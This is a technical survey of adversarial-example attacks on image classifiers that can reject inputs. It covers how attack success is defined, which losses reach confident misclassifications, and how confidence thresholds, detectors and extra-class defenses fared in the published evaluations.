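# Attack objectives for defenses that can reject an input: how success is defined, optimized and measured

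## What an attack must achieve against a classifier that can decline to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a spoken command, to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it the wrong class. By 2017 researchers had found adversarial examples in nearly every domain that uses neural networks, and defenses meant to classify them correctly had mostly failed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) recounts that designers then tried to detect the altered inputs and refuse to classify them, which seemed easier.

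To succeed against a classifier that can reject inputs, an attack must produce an altered input that is both misclassified and accepted. The attack's objective therefore has to include the defense's rejection procedure. An evaluation that leaves this procedure out measures the robustness of a classifier that cannot reject inputs.

### Classifiers and perturbation budgets

Given an input x, a neural network with N classes computes N numbers z_1(x), …, z_N(x), called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

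p_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The value p_i(x) is usually read as the probability that x belongs to class i, and the largest of these values as the classifier's confidence. The predicted class f(x) is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability.

Here y is the true class of the input x, and x′ is the altered input. The attacker must keep x′ within a perturbation budget ε, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε for some stated distance. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel value, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L0 counts the pixels that differ. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255 in L∞, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

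The budget is based on the assumption that small changes to an input don't change its true class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the budget is a poor model of what real attackers do, but argues for keeping it because a system that fails under this restriction will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

### Two standard attacks

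Most attacks on neural networks use gradient steps. The attacker picks an attack loss L(x′, y), a smooth function that grows as x′ gets closer to meeting the attacker's goal, and computes how a small change to each pixel would increase it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this inside a fixed budget. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack starts at a random point within distance ε of x and repeats the step

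x_{k+1} = Proj( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. The sign is specific to the L∞ version; other distances scale the gradient differently. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient methods would not do much better. Those runs used cross-entropy loss, −log p_y(x′), on networks that could not reject an input, so the result does not show that the same holds for a loss that also accounts for rejection.

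The other standard attack looks for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, solve a problem of the form

minimize ‖x′ − x‖ − c · L(x′, y)

over all valid images x′. (They wrote it with a loss to be made small; the sign here is flipped so that a larger L always favours the attacker.) The constant c sets the trade-off. When c is too small the distance term dominates and the class never changes, and when c is too large the attack alters the image more than it needs to. In their runs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though with larger changes. They therefore ran a binary search over c. The attack returns a distance, which one can then compare with ε.

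### Four rules for deciding whether to answer

A defense that can reject inputs predicts a class f(x) and applies an acceptance test A(x). It outputs f(x) if A(x) holds and otherwise gives no class, which is usually written ⊥. The idea is much older than adversarial examples. *ATRO* (2020), a method for training classifiers with a rejection option, traces it to work by Chow in 1957. Most of the relevant defenses use one of four types of acceptance test.

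- Under a confidence rule, A(x) holds if the highest probability, max_i p_i(x), is at least a threshold τ.
- Under a detector rule, A(x) holds if g(x) ≤ τ, where the score g(x) rises with the apparent likelihood that x is adversarial. The detector g may be a second neural network, or a statistic such as how unusual the network's internal activations on x are beside those on training images.
- Under a stability rule, A(x) holds if the prediction on x stays close to the prediction on a transformed copy T(x), so that D(p(x), p(T(x))) ≤ τ for some distance D. The transformation might be blurring or added noise. One defense of this kind, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, later attacked, compares logits before and after random noise, on the assumption that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than clean ones.
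- Under an extra-class rule, the network has an output N+1 for adversarial inputs, and A(x) holds if that output does not have the highest logit. The class f(x) is then the best of the first N.

All four fit the general form in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), where the system answers if a certainty score M(x) reaches a threshold and otherwise returns "don't know". The choice of rule determines what an attacker has to differentiate. Confidence and the extra class come directly from the classifier's outputs. A separate detector has its own gradients, which may conflict with the classifier's. A stability rule requires at least two passes through the network, often with randomness in one of them.

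### The success condition

Faced with x′, the defended system can answer y, answer some other class, or reject. Only a wrong answer gives the attacker what a misclassification gives against an undefended model. The success condition is therefore

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and A(x′) holds, and f(x′) ≠ y

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, states the same condition by requiring that the system's output on x′ be neither y nor ⊥. The robust error with rejection is the share of inputs for which some x′ meets this condition. Tramèr also counts an input as an error if the system rejects or misclassifies its unaltered form, because otherwise a defense that rejected everything would get a perfect score. This measure does not penalize a defense for rejecting a slightly altered input, but Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness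 with Rejection*, argue that such rejections should be penalized.

With f held fixed, an acceptance test can only remove points from the set of successful inputs. But robust error counts x as a failure if even one point remains in that set, so a defense could reject 999 of every 1,000 misclassified points around x and still fail on x.

A made-up example with three classes (cat, dog and fox) shows the condition at work. The true class is cat. The clean image x has logits 4.0, 1.0 and 0.0, which give probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. An altered image x′ within the budget has logits 1.8, 2.0 and 0.5, and probabilities 0.401, 0.490 and 0.109. An undefended classifier answers "dog", so the attack has succeeded. Now put each rule in front of the same classifier, assuming that the extra-class network keeps the original three logits:

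| Rule | Accepts if | Clean x | Altered x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | highest probability is at least 0.8 | 0.936: accept | 0.490: reject |
| Detector | score is at most 0.5 | 0.1: accept | 0.7: reject |
| Stability | probabilities move by at most 0.3 in total after blurring | 0.08: accept | 0.53: reject |
| Extra class | extra logit is not the highest | −1.0 against 4.0: accept | 2.6 against 2.0: reject |

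If blurring changes the logits of x′ to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, its probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their absolute differences from the probabilities before blurring add up to 0.53, which gives the stability figure for x′.

So x′ fails against all four defenses, but one failed input is little evidence about any of them. Suppose another image within the budget has logits 0.5, 3.5 and 0.0. Its probability for dog is 0.926, which is high enough to pass the confidence rule and succeed. If its detector score is 0.8, it still fails against the detector, so an attacker has to search separately for each rule.

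### From a yes-or-no condition to an attack loss

An attacker cannot optimize the success condition directly with gradient steps. The condition is either met or unmet, so its gradient with respect to x′ is zero almost everywhere. For example, raising the dog logit from 1.5 to 1.7 while the cat logit stays at 1.8 brings the attacker closer to success, but the condition is still unmet.

An attack loss has to measure how close the classifier is to making an error. For an undefended classifier, a simple choice is the margin, the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. The margin is −3.0 on the clean cat image and 0.2 on x′. Many attacks add an adjustable constant that sets the minimum margin to aim for, which is useful against defenses that reject low-confidence inputs.

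The choice of loss alone can decide whether an attack succeeds. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class. Two of the losses measured how far the target class fell behind the highest-scoring other class, one using probabilities and the other using logits. For the hardest target classes on MNIST, under one way of keeping pixel values valid, the probability version succeeded on 18% of images and the logit version on 100%. Because of the softmax, the target's probability is almost flat near a clean image and climbs steeply closer to the adversarial example. For one probability-based loss, they measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single constant c, which weights the loss against the distance term, can balance the two terms at both points.

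A loss can also have a flaw that better optimization won't fix. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. To test this, they ask whether an input that achieves the best possible value of the loss could still fail as an attack. If it could, the loss is inconsistent. The only problem with the 18% loss above was that it was hard to optimize; it passes this test because it reaches its best value exactly when the target class wins.

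When a classifier can reject inputs, it is easy to choose an attack objective that doesn't match the definition of success. For example, an attacker facing the detector rule above, with its threshold of 0.5, might maximize the sum of the margin and the slack, which is 0.5 minus the detector score. A candidate with a margin of 3.0 and a detector score of 0.8 then totals 2.7, while one with a margin of 0.3 and a score of 0.4 totals only 0.4. The sum ranks the first candidate higher, although the detector rejects it and the second candidate succeeds. Using the smaller of the two terms instead gives −0.3 and 0.1, which ranks them correctly. This smaller term is positive only when the system accepts the input and misclassifies it. An attack that maximizes the sum could return only rejected inputs even after a million steps, making a vulnerable defense look robust.

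### Detection rates and false positives

Papers on detectors often report a detection rate, the share of adversarial examples that the defense rejects. This rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate, the share of unmodified inputs that the defense wrongly rejects, because a system that rejects every input has a detection rate of 100%.

On CIFAR-10, two of the detectors in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 survey caught 70% of adversarial examples while rejecting 40% of clean images. If 10 of 1,000 inputs were attacks, a system with those rates would stop 7 attacks and reject 396 legitimate inputs. Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

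The threshold affects both numbers. Lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.45 in the toy confidence rule would make it accept more clean images, but it would also accept x′. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) sets τ from clean data alone, so that the defense rejects at most 1% of the clean inputs it would have classified correctly. Fixing τ before any attack runs prevents the defender from tuning it to the adversarial examples in the test.

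A detection rate can mislead about attack success, even when reported with a false positive rate, because the classifier may label some altered inputs correctly. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics* points out that networks trained on adversarial examples classify more than half of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 correctly. Accepting such an input lowers the detection rate but doesn't help the attacker. The robust error with rejection avoids this problem by counting only the inputs that meet the success condition.

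### What the attacker knows

A claim of robustness holds only relative to a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The success condition defines the goal, and the budget ε limits the capabilities. Evaluations of rejecting defenses have differed most in how much they assume the attacker knows.

An oblivious attack targets the undefended classifier f and ignores the acceptance test. In their survey, Carlini and Wagner call an attacker who does this a zero-knowledge adversary. Such an attack tends to produce images like the toy image x′. Its search for the smallest change stops soon after "dog" overtakes "cat", so f labels the image with low confidence, and the label is probably unstable under blurring. An adaptive attack is designed against the defense and includes A(x′) in its loss. An attacker with intermediate knowledge may know the kind of defense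 but not its trained parameters, and can train a substitute to attack instead.

The standard threat model assumes the attacker knows the whole defense, including the classifier's architecture and weights, the detector, the transformation and the threshold. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when its design is public. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input qualifies, provided the attacker knows its distribution, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

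An oblivious test can show that a defense is broken, but passing one shows only that the defense can recognize inputs from an attack that was not trying to evade it. Carlini and Wagner's survey included oblivious attacks to show that some detectors failed even against those, but later papers cited it as a precedent for testing only against such attacks. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that Carlini and Wagner regretted not having made their purpose explicit.

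Knowing how a defense works does not guarantee a good attack on it. By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive evaluation by their own authors, yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they selected from leading conferences. The original authors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

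## Rejecting low-confidence inputs, and attacks built to be confident (2017–2021)

The confidence rule takes the least computation of any way to let a classifier reject inputs, because it needs only one network, unlike an ensemble that rejects an input when its members disagree. It also seemed well suited to the attacks of the time, which tended to give the wrong class only low confidence. DeepFool, for example, repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary and stops as soon as the predicted class changes. A threshold on confidence should reject such images and still accept most clean ones.

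Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found some support for this hope using Gaussian processes, which compute an uncertainty along with each prediction. The uncertainty differed between altered and clean inputs, and in many of their scenarios they could reject adversarial examples even with thresholds they had not optimized.

### SafetyNet's ratio test

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) paired a confidence test with a detector that turns the activations of a late layer into a coarse code and compares that code with stored examples. Lu and colleagues observed a trade-off between high confidence and evading the detector. Images that the network misclassified with high confidence tended to have abnormal activations, which the detector caught. DeepFool's barely misclassified images sometimes got past the detector, but their confidence was low, so a confidence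 test would cover the cases where the detector was weakest.

SafetyNet measures confidence by the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest. An image with 60% for dog and 15% for cat has a ratio of 0.25. SafetyNet rejects an image if its ratio exceeds 0.25 on CIFAR-10, or 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, the ratio depends only on the gap between the two highest logits. To pass this test, an image needs a gap of at least ln 4 (about 1.39) on CIFAR-10, or ln 2 (about 0.69) on ImageNet.

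The test rejected 7.2% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 11.0% on ImageNet. Lu and colleagues then attacked the classifier and the detector together, and applied the ratio test to the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, a joint version of DeepFool produced misclassified and undetected images in 22.0% of cases without the ratio test and 8.3% with it. On ImageNet, the test cut DeepFool's success rate from 45.3% to 2.3%, but it cut the rate of an attack that changes few pixels only from 25.2% to 23.2%. Images from the second attack had a mean confidence of 76.8%, close to the 81.6% for clean images.

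Lu and colleagues also ran the joint attacks against an earlier detector, a small neural network whose gradients are easier to follow. The L2 attack on CIFAR-10 produced images with a mean confidence of 96.7%, slightly above the 95.5% of clean images. The ratio test rejected 5.5% of them, a lower rate than for clean images. The images made against SafetyNet probably had low confidence because its detector was hard to optimize against, since these results show that adversarial examples do not have low confidence in general.

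### A loss that sets the confidence

Carlini and Wagner had already published, in 2016, a loss that lets the attacker choose how confident the wrong answer should be. For a target class t, the attacker minimizes

ℓ(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is the highest other logit minus the target's logit, so it is negative once the target's logit is the highest. When the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ, the loss stays at −κ and its gradient is zero. Only the distance term still has a gradient, so the remaining steps make the change to the input smaller. Without the floor at −κ, the attack would keep raising the target's logit even when that required a larger change. Carlini and Wagner call the results low-confidence adversarial examples when κ is 0 and high-confidence adversarial examples when κ is large.

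They first used a large κ to make adversarial examples transfer, so that images built against one network would also fool another. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. The share of images that also fooled the second network rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, a defense that trains a network on another network's output probabilities, the attack needed a κ of 40 to reach 100%.

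Against a confidence threshold τ, the attacker can calculate a sufficient κ in advance. Suppose the target leads each of the other N − 1 classes by at least κ. Then

p_t = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i − z_t)) ≥ 1 / (1 + (N − 1)e^{−κ})

and the right-hand side is at least τ when

κ ≥ ln( (N − 1) · τ / (1 − τ) )

With ten classes and a threshold of 0.9, this gives κ = ln 81, about 4.39. This covers the attacker's worst case, in which the nine other classes tie. If one other class holds nearly all the remaining probability, a lead just above ln 9, about 2.20, is enough, and no smaller lead can reach 0.9. The required κ grows slowly with the threshold and the number of classes. It is 6.79 for a threshold of 0.99 with ten classes, and 9.10 for a threshold of 0.9 with 1,000 classes. For SafetyNet's ratio test, the number of classes doesn't matter, and κ = ln 4 always suffices on CIFAR-10.

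### What a larger κ costs

A larger lead usually requires a larger change to the image. Carlini and Wagner give no table of distortion against κ, but one of their measurements allows a rough estimate. Along the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Assume that the target's lead is also linear and keeps the same slope beyond the class boundary. If the target trails by m on the clean image and overtakes at distance d, a lead of κ then takes a distance of about

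d · (1 + κ/m)

For m = 10 and κ = 4.39, the attacker needs 44% more distance, or more than that if the slope flattens past the boundary. The increase also depends on the scale of the logits. If a network's logits are all 100 times larger, m is 100 times larger too, and the same κ adds only about 0.4% to the distance. Defensive distillation comes close to this case. In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the absolute values of a distilled network's logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 for an ordinary network.

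A confidence threshold therefore stops an attack only if the extra distance takes the image outside the budget ε. A more complex measure of uncertainty does not necessarily help. Earlier researchers had found clear differences in uncertainty between clean and altered images in Bayesian neural networks, which treat their weights as uncertain. But they had mostly tested these networks with simple fast-gradient attacks. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) presents images that look like the originals and fool these networks without changing the uncertainty measures.

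### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Whether the extra distance fits inside the budget depends on how the defender trained the network. Mądry and colleagues' method trains networks on PGD examples generated during training. In *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) argued that this method makes confident errors rare even when it does not prevent all errors.

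The argument takes a few lines. For each input, take the highest cross-entropy loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, and let E be the average of these values. If some perturbation gives a wrong class a probability of at least p, the true class has at most 1 − p, so the worst loss on that input is at least −ln(1 − p). By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with such a perturbation is at most

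E / (−ln(1 − p))

For example, with E = 0.5, the bound is 72% for p = 0.5, 22% for p = 0.9 and 11% for p = 0.99. E is the weak point because training only approximates it, using a finite sample and a gradient search that can miss the worst perturbation.

In their first test, Wu and colleagues used 300 random CIFAR-10 images and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an L∞ budget). They modified Carlini and Wagner's attack to search for wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. The attack succeeded on 277 images against an ordinary network and on 26 against the adversarially trained one.

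In a second test, they ran PGD with ten random starts and 100 steps against every wrong class, and kept the most confident result for each of 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. The table gives the share of images for which the attack found an accepted wrong answer on the adversarially trained network.

| Budget (L∞) | No rejection | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
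|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Clean images rejected | 0% | 10–13% | 14–18% | 24–27% |

At a budget of 0.010, rejection removed most of the successful attacks. At 0.030, a threshold of 0.90 removed only about one in seven, although it rejected 10% of clean images. On the ordinary network, even at the smallest budget, a threshold of 0.99 lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

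Against the adversarially trained network, at a budget of 0.030 and a confidence of 0.9, the first attack succeeded on 8.7% of images and the second on 29.7%. Chance differences between the images are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the first attack probably missed many confident errors. From the first result, Wu and colleagues had estimated with 90% confidence that at most 18.7% of inputs have such an error nearby, but their second attack's success rate was above that limit.

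They concluded that the network "loses control" of its confidence near 0.03, and suggested two causes. Gradient search during training may explore only a small part of such a large region, and the region may contain images close to random noise, for which no confident answer makes sense. They proposed enforcing confident correct answers only in a small neighbourhood of each training image and encouraging low confidence farther out.

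### Training confidence to fall away from the data

Stutz, Hein and Schiele developed a training method along these lines in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. Ordinary adversarial training asks for the true class with full probability everywhere within the budget. Confidence-calibrated training asks for less and less confidence as the perturbation δ grows. With K classes, the network learns to output the distribution

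λ(δ) · (all probability on y) + (1 − λ(δ)) · (1/K for every class)

where λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the drop steep. With ten classes, the desired probability for the true class is 1 on the clean image, about 0.41 at a tenth of the budget, and barely above 0.10 at half. Each training batch is half clean and half adversarial, so the network still learns to be confident on clean images. Stutz and colleagues hoped the network would extend the low confidence to regions outside the budget and to other kinds of change, neither of which it saw in training.

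The method can also improve accuracy on clean images. Stutz and colleagues consider a problem with only two inputs, exactly ε apart and from different classes. Ordinary adversarial training uses full probability for each class as the target at the same points, so the classifier gets the rarer input wrong. Confidence-calibrated training uses a uniform distribution as the target at distance ε, so the clean label decides the prediction and the classifier gets both inputs right.

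Standard PGD is a poor test of such a network. It maximizes cross-entropy, which lowers the probability of the true class without requiring any wrong class to become probable. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. One candidate gives the true class 0.02 and the best wrong class 0.15, while another gives them 0.25 and 0.70. Cross-entropy favours the first, which the defense rejects, over the second, which succeeds. Stutz and colleagues therefore maximize the quantity that the threshold tests:

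max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of max_{k≠y} p_k(x + δ)

Stutz and colleagues use this attack in both training and evaluation. For any threshold above 0.5, an input succeeds exactly when its largest wrong-class probability reaches the threshold, so the loss is consistent. The loss is still hard to optimize, because the trained network's probabilities are nearly flat over much of the budget. They therefore added momentum and applied a step only if it raised the objective, reducing the step size otherwise. The attack needed up to 1,000 steps against networks trained this way, while 200 were enough against ordinary adversarially trained ones.

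Stutz and colleagues describe their clean-data threshold, which rejects at most 1% of correctly classified images, as one set at a 99% true positive rate. Their error measure then divides two counts:

- the numerator counts test inputs for which some allowed perturbation is both accepted and misclassified;
- the denominator counts test inputs for which some allowed perturbation is accepted at all.

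If 950 of 1,000 inputs have an accepted perturbation and 300 have one that is also misclassified, this confidence-thresholded error is 300/950, or 31.6%. The robust error with rejection would be 300/1,000, or 30%, if it counted only successful attacks. The two are close when the threshold rejects few clean images, because the unaltered image is an allowed perturbation and so most inputs stay in the denominator. With no threshold, the confidence-thresholded error equals ordinary robust error.

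For each test image, Stutz and colleagues pooled the results of seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the most confident error. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, pooling raised the new network's error from 23.6% under the best single run to 39.1%. The error for ordinary adversarial training rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%, so an evaluation with one strong run would have overstated the new method's advantage.

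The next table compares the two training methods on the pooled attacks. Each network could reject inputs using its own threshold, and both had trained only on L∞ perturbations of up to 0.03. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

| Attack | SVHN, ordinary adversarial training | SVHN, confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated |
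|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

Confidence-calibrated training improved most clearly on ordinary adversarial training against distances that neither network had trained on. On CIFAR-10 at the training budget, it did somewhat worse, and attacks against it succeeded on more than two-thirds of the images. But its error on accepted clean images was 6.7%, compared with 15.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

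### Coupled rejection metrics

A single confidence score can be high for a wrong class. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics*, by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, begins with a score that avoids this problem, called true confidence, which is the probability p_y that the network gives the true class. Among inputs that pass a confidence threshold of 1/2, meaning the network's highest probability is above 1/2, true confidence perfectly separates right predictions from wrong ones. If the prediction is right, p_y is that highest probability, so it is above 1/2. If the prediction is wrong, another class has a probability above 1/2, and p_y must be below 1/2 because the probabilities sum to 1.

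A deployed system can't compute p_y, because it doesn't know the true class. Pang and colleagues train a small additional network to output a number h(x) between 0 and 1, and define the rectified confidence as

R(x) = c(x) · h(x)

where c(x) is the highest class probability. Training pushes R(x) towards p_y, so the ideal h(x) is p_y/c(x), which equals 1 when the prediction is right. Their theorem allows for some error in h. Suppose that h(x) is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, for some ξ below 1, and that c(x) is above 1/(2 − ξ). For a right prediction, h(x) is at least 1 − ξ/2, so

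R(x) ≥ c(x)(1 − ξ/2) > 1/2

For a wrong prediction, p_y is at most 1 − c(x), so

R(x) ≤ 1 − c(x) + c(x)ξ/2 = 1 − c(x)(1 − ξ/2) < 1/2

Rejecting inputs first on c(x) and then on R(x) would therefore leave only correct answers. The required confidence is 0.53 for ξ = 0.1, 0.67 for ξ = 0.5 and 0.91 for ξ = 0.9.

The proof is sound, but its main condition is that h is accurate on the altered image. The attacker chooses that image and can look for one on which h is badly wrong. The defender cannot check the condition, because computing ξ requires the true class. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only some inputs, about half of the adversarial points in one of their tests.

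Their main experiments also use a simpler rejection rule than the theorem does. To compare fairly with other defenses, they reject on R(x) alone and set the threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified inputs. On CIFAR-10, under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 aimed only at the classifier, an adversarially trained network had 58.2% accuracy on accepted inputs using R(x) and 57.3% using plain confidence.

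Pang and colleagues built five attack losses for adaptive tests. Each adds a term for misleading the classifier to a weighted term for misleading the rejector. The classifier term raises either the cross-entropy or the confidence directly, and the rejector term raises either log R(x) or the mismatch between R(x) and p_y. One of the five also runs a separate attack towards each wrong class. Against attacks with 500 steps, ten restarts and several weights, R(x) still gave higher accuracy than the baselines. But because all five losses are weighted sums, optimizing them can produce inputs that the defense rejects, as in the earlier detector example, and trying several weights only reduces this problem.

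Another adaptive test searched for the smallest change that fools both the classifier and the R(x) rejector. Measured in L∞, this change was about 2.6 times as large as the one needed to fool the classifier alone. That ratio overstates the protection in ordinary use, because Pang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if R(x) exceeded its median on the training set, a threshold that would reject about half of the training images.

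### How the defenses fared against stronger attacks

Pang and colleagues also tested earlier defenses, and confidence-calibrated training lost the most accuracy when they changed the attack. Its accuracy on accepted inputs fell from 51.7% under the 100-step PGD attack to 34.2% under a multi-targeted attack, which runs once for every wrong class and keeps the best result. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network that rejected on R(x) fell only from 58.2% to 56.2%. Adding R(x) to confidence-calibrated training raised its accuracy under the multi-targeted attack only to 36.5%.

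Stutz and colleagues had already found the weakness behind this drop. Their pooled attacks produced an error of 68.4% on CIFAR-10, or an accuracy of 31.6%, which is close to the later 34.2%. The two evaluations used different networks and thresholds, so the match is only approximate. The 51.7% figure looks too high because it came from a PGD attack that targeted only the classifier and was not designed to produce confident wrong answers.

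The R(x) defense produced an even larger gap between attacks. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on classifiers that cannot reject, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.6% without rejection and 84.3% with it. AutoAttack is not designed to evade a rejector, and it returns the unaltered image whenever it fails. The 84.3% was therefore measured on a mix of clean images and adversarial images that were not optimized to pass the rejection test. It is 28 points higher than the defense's accuracy under the multi-targeted attack.

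## Detectors and an extra class for adversarial inputs (2017)

A confidence threshold uses a number that the classifier already computes. In early 2017, several groups instead built separate tests for adversarial inputs, usually by training a network to recognize them. Carlini and Wagner took ten such methods from the first seven papers on the subject and bypassed all of them.

They ran up to three tests on each method. The first was an oblivious attack, using the smallest-change attack they had published in 2016. The second was an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defense. If only the adaptive attack worked, they also tried an attacker with intermediate knowledge, who trains a substitute model on other data. All their attacks were targeted. Because their attack has no fixed budget, they measured a defense by how often the attack succeeded and by the mean L2 distance it needed, which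 they call distortion. The mean distortion against an unprotected MNIST network was 2.05.

### An extra class needs no new attack loss

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed an extra-class rule in which the defender trains an ordinary network with N classes and generates adversarial examples against it from the training images. The defender then trains a new network on both the clean and the altered images, labeling every altered image as class N+1. On MNIST, the new network wrongly rejected about 0.5% of clean images.

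Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues attacked the retrained network directly, so their test was not oblivious. The network rejected at least 99.78% of images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step to raise the cross-entropy. It rejected 83.76% of images from JSMA, a targeted attack that changes a few pixels at a time. They never let JSMA target the extra class, since an attacker gains nothing from a rejected image. FGSM has no such restriction, so it can raise the cross-entropy by getting the image rejected, because raising the extra class's logit lowers the true class's probability.

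In their own tests, an extra class trained only on FGSM images caught 9.63% of JSMA images, and the other 90.37% succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner retrained the network on images from their own, stronger attack. The retrained network rejected 98.5% of oblivious attacks and classified about half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% succeeded. When they ran the same attack unchanged on the retrained network, it succeeded every time, and the mean distortion rose by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

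The attack needed no change because its margin loss compares the target class with every other output of the network. On the retrained network, the inner part of that loss is

max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), with i running from 1 to N+1

This is negative only if the target's logit is higher than the logits of all other real classes and the extra class. The classifier then outputs the attacker's chosen wrong class and the defense accepts the input, so the loss covers both conditions for success.

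The altered cat image from the earlier toy example has logits of 1.8 for cat, 2.0 for dog and 0.5 for fox, and an extra logit of 2.6. For an attacker aiming at dog, the inner difference on the original network is 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2, so an attack with κ = 0 has already reached its goal. On the retrained network, the difference is 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6, so gradient steps raise the dog logit and lower the extra one until dog is the highest of the four.

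In an untargeted attack, the attacker has to keep the extra class among the classes that a wrong answer must outscore, but exclude it from the wrong answers that count as success. Otherwise the loss rewards rejection, as it does for FGSM.

Hiding the parameters did not help the defender either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained one network on each half. They then built attacks on one network and tried them on the other. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time both with and without the extra class, at a mean distortion of 5.3 with it and 5.1 without it.

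### Separate detectors

In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to label images as clean or adversarial. This detector was over 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. To test whether an attacker could disguise adversarial images, they took images that already fooled the classifier and applied FGSM again, this time against the detector. The detector still flagged all of them, and Gong and colleagues concluded that it was robust.

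That conclusion rested on a weak test. The attack took gradients from the detector alone, so nothing in its objective kept the image misclassified. It also used the same kind of perturbation the detector was trained on. When Gong and colleagues applied the attack to clean images, the detector flagged almost all of those too, which suggests that it had learned to recognize the noise FGSM adds. If so, adding more of that noise would be unlikely to fool it. They also found that a detector trained on CIFAR-10 images with an FGSM step of 0.03 caught 99.97% of attacks at that step size but only 0.3% at 0.01.

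Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached their detector to the inner layers of the classifier, a type of deep convolutional network called a ResNet. They froze the classifier's weights and trained only the detector. Unlike Gong and colleagues, they wrote an attack on both networks at once. Each step moves the image in the direction

(1 − σ) · sign(∇J_cls) + σ · sign(∇J_det)

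where J_cls is the classifier's cross-entropy for the true class, J_det is the detector's cross-entropy for the label "adversarial", and σ sets the balance. Where the two gradients agree on a pixel, it moves by a full step. Where they disagree and σ is 0.4, it moves by only a fifth of a step, in the direction that fools the classifier.

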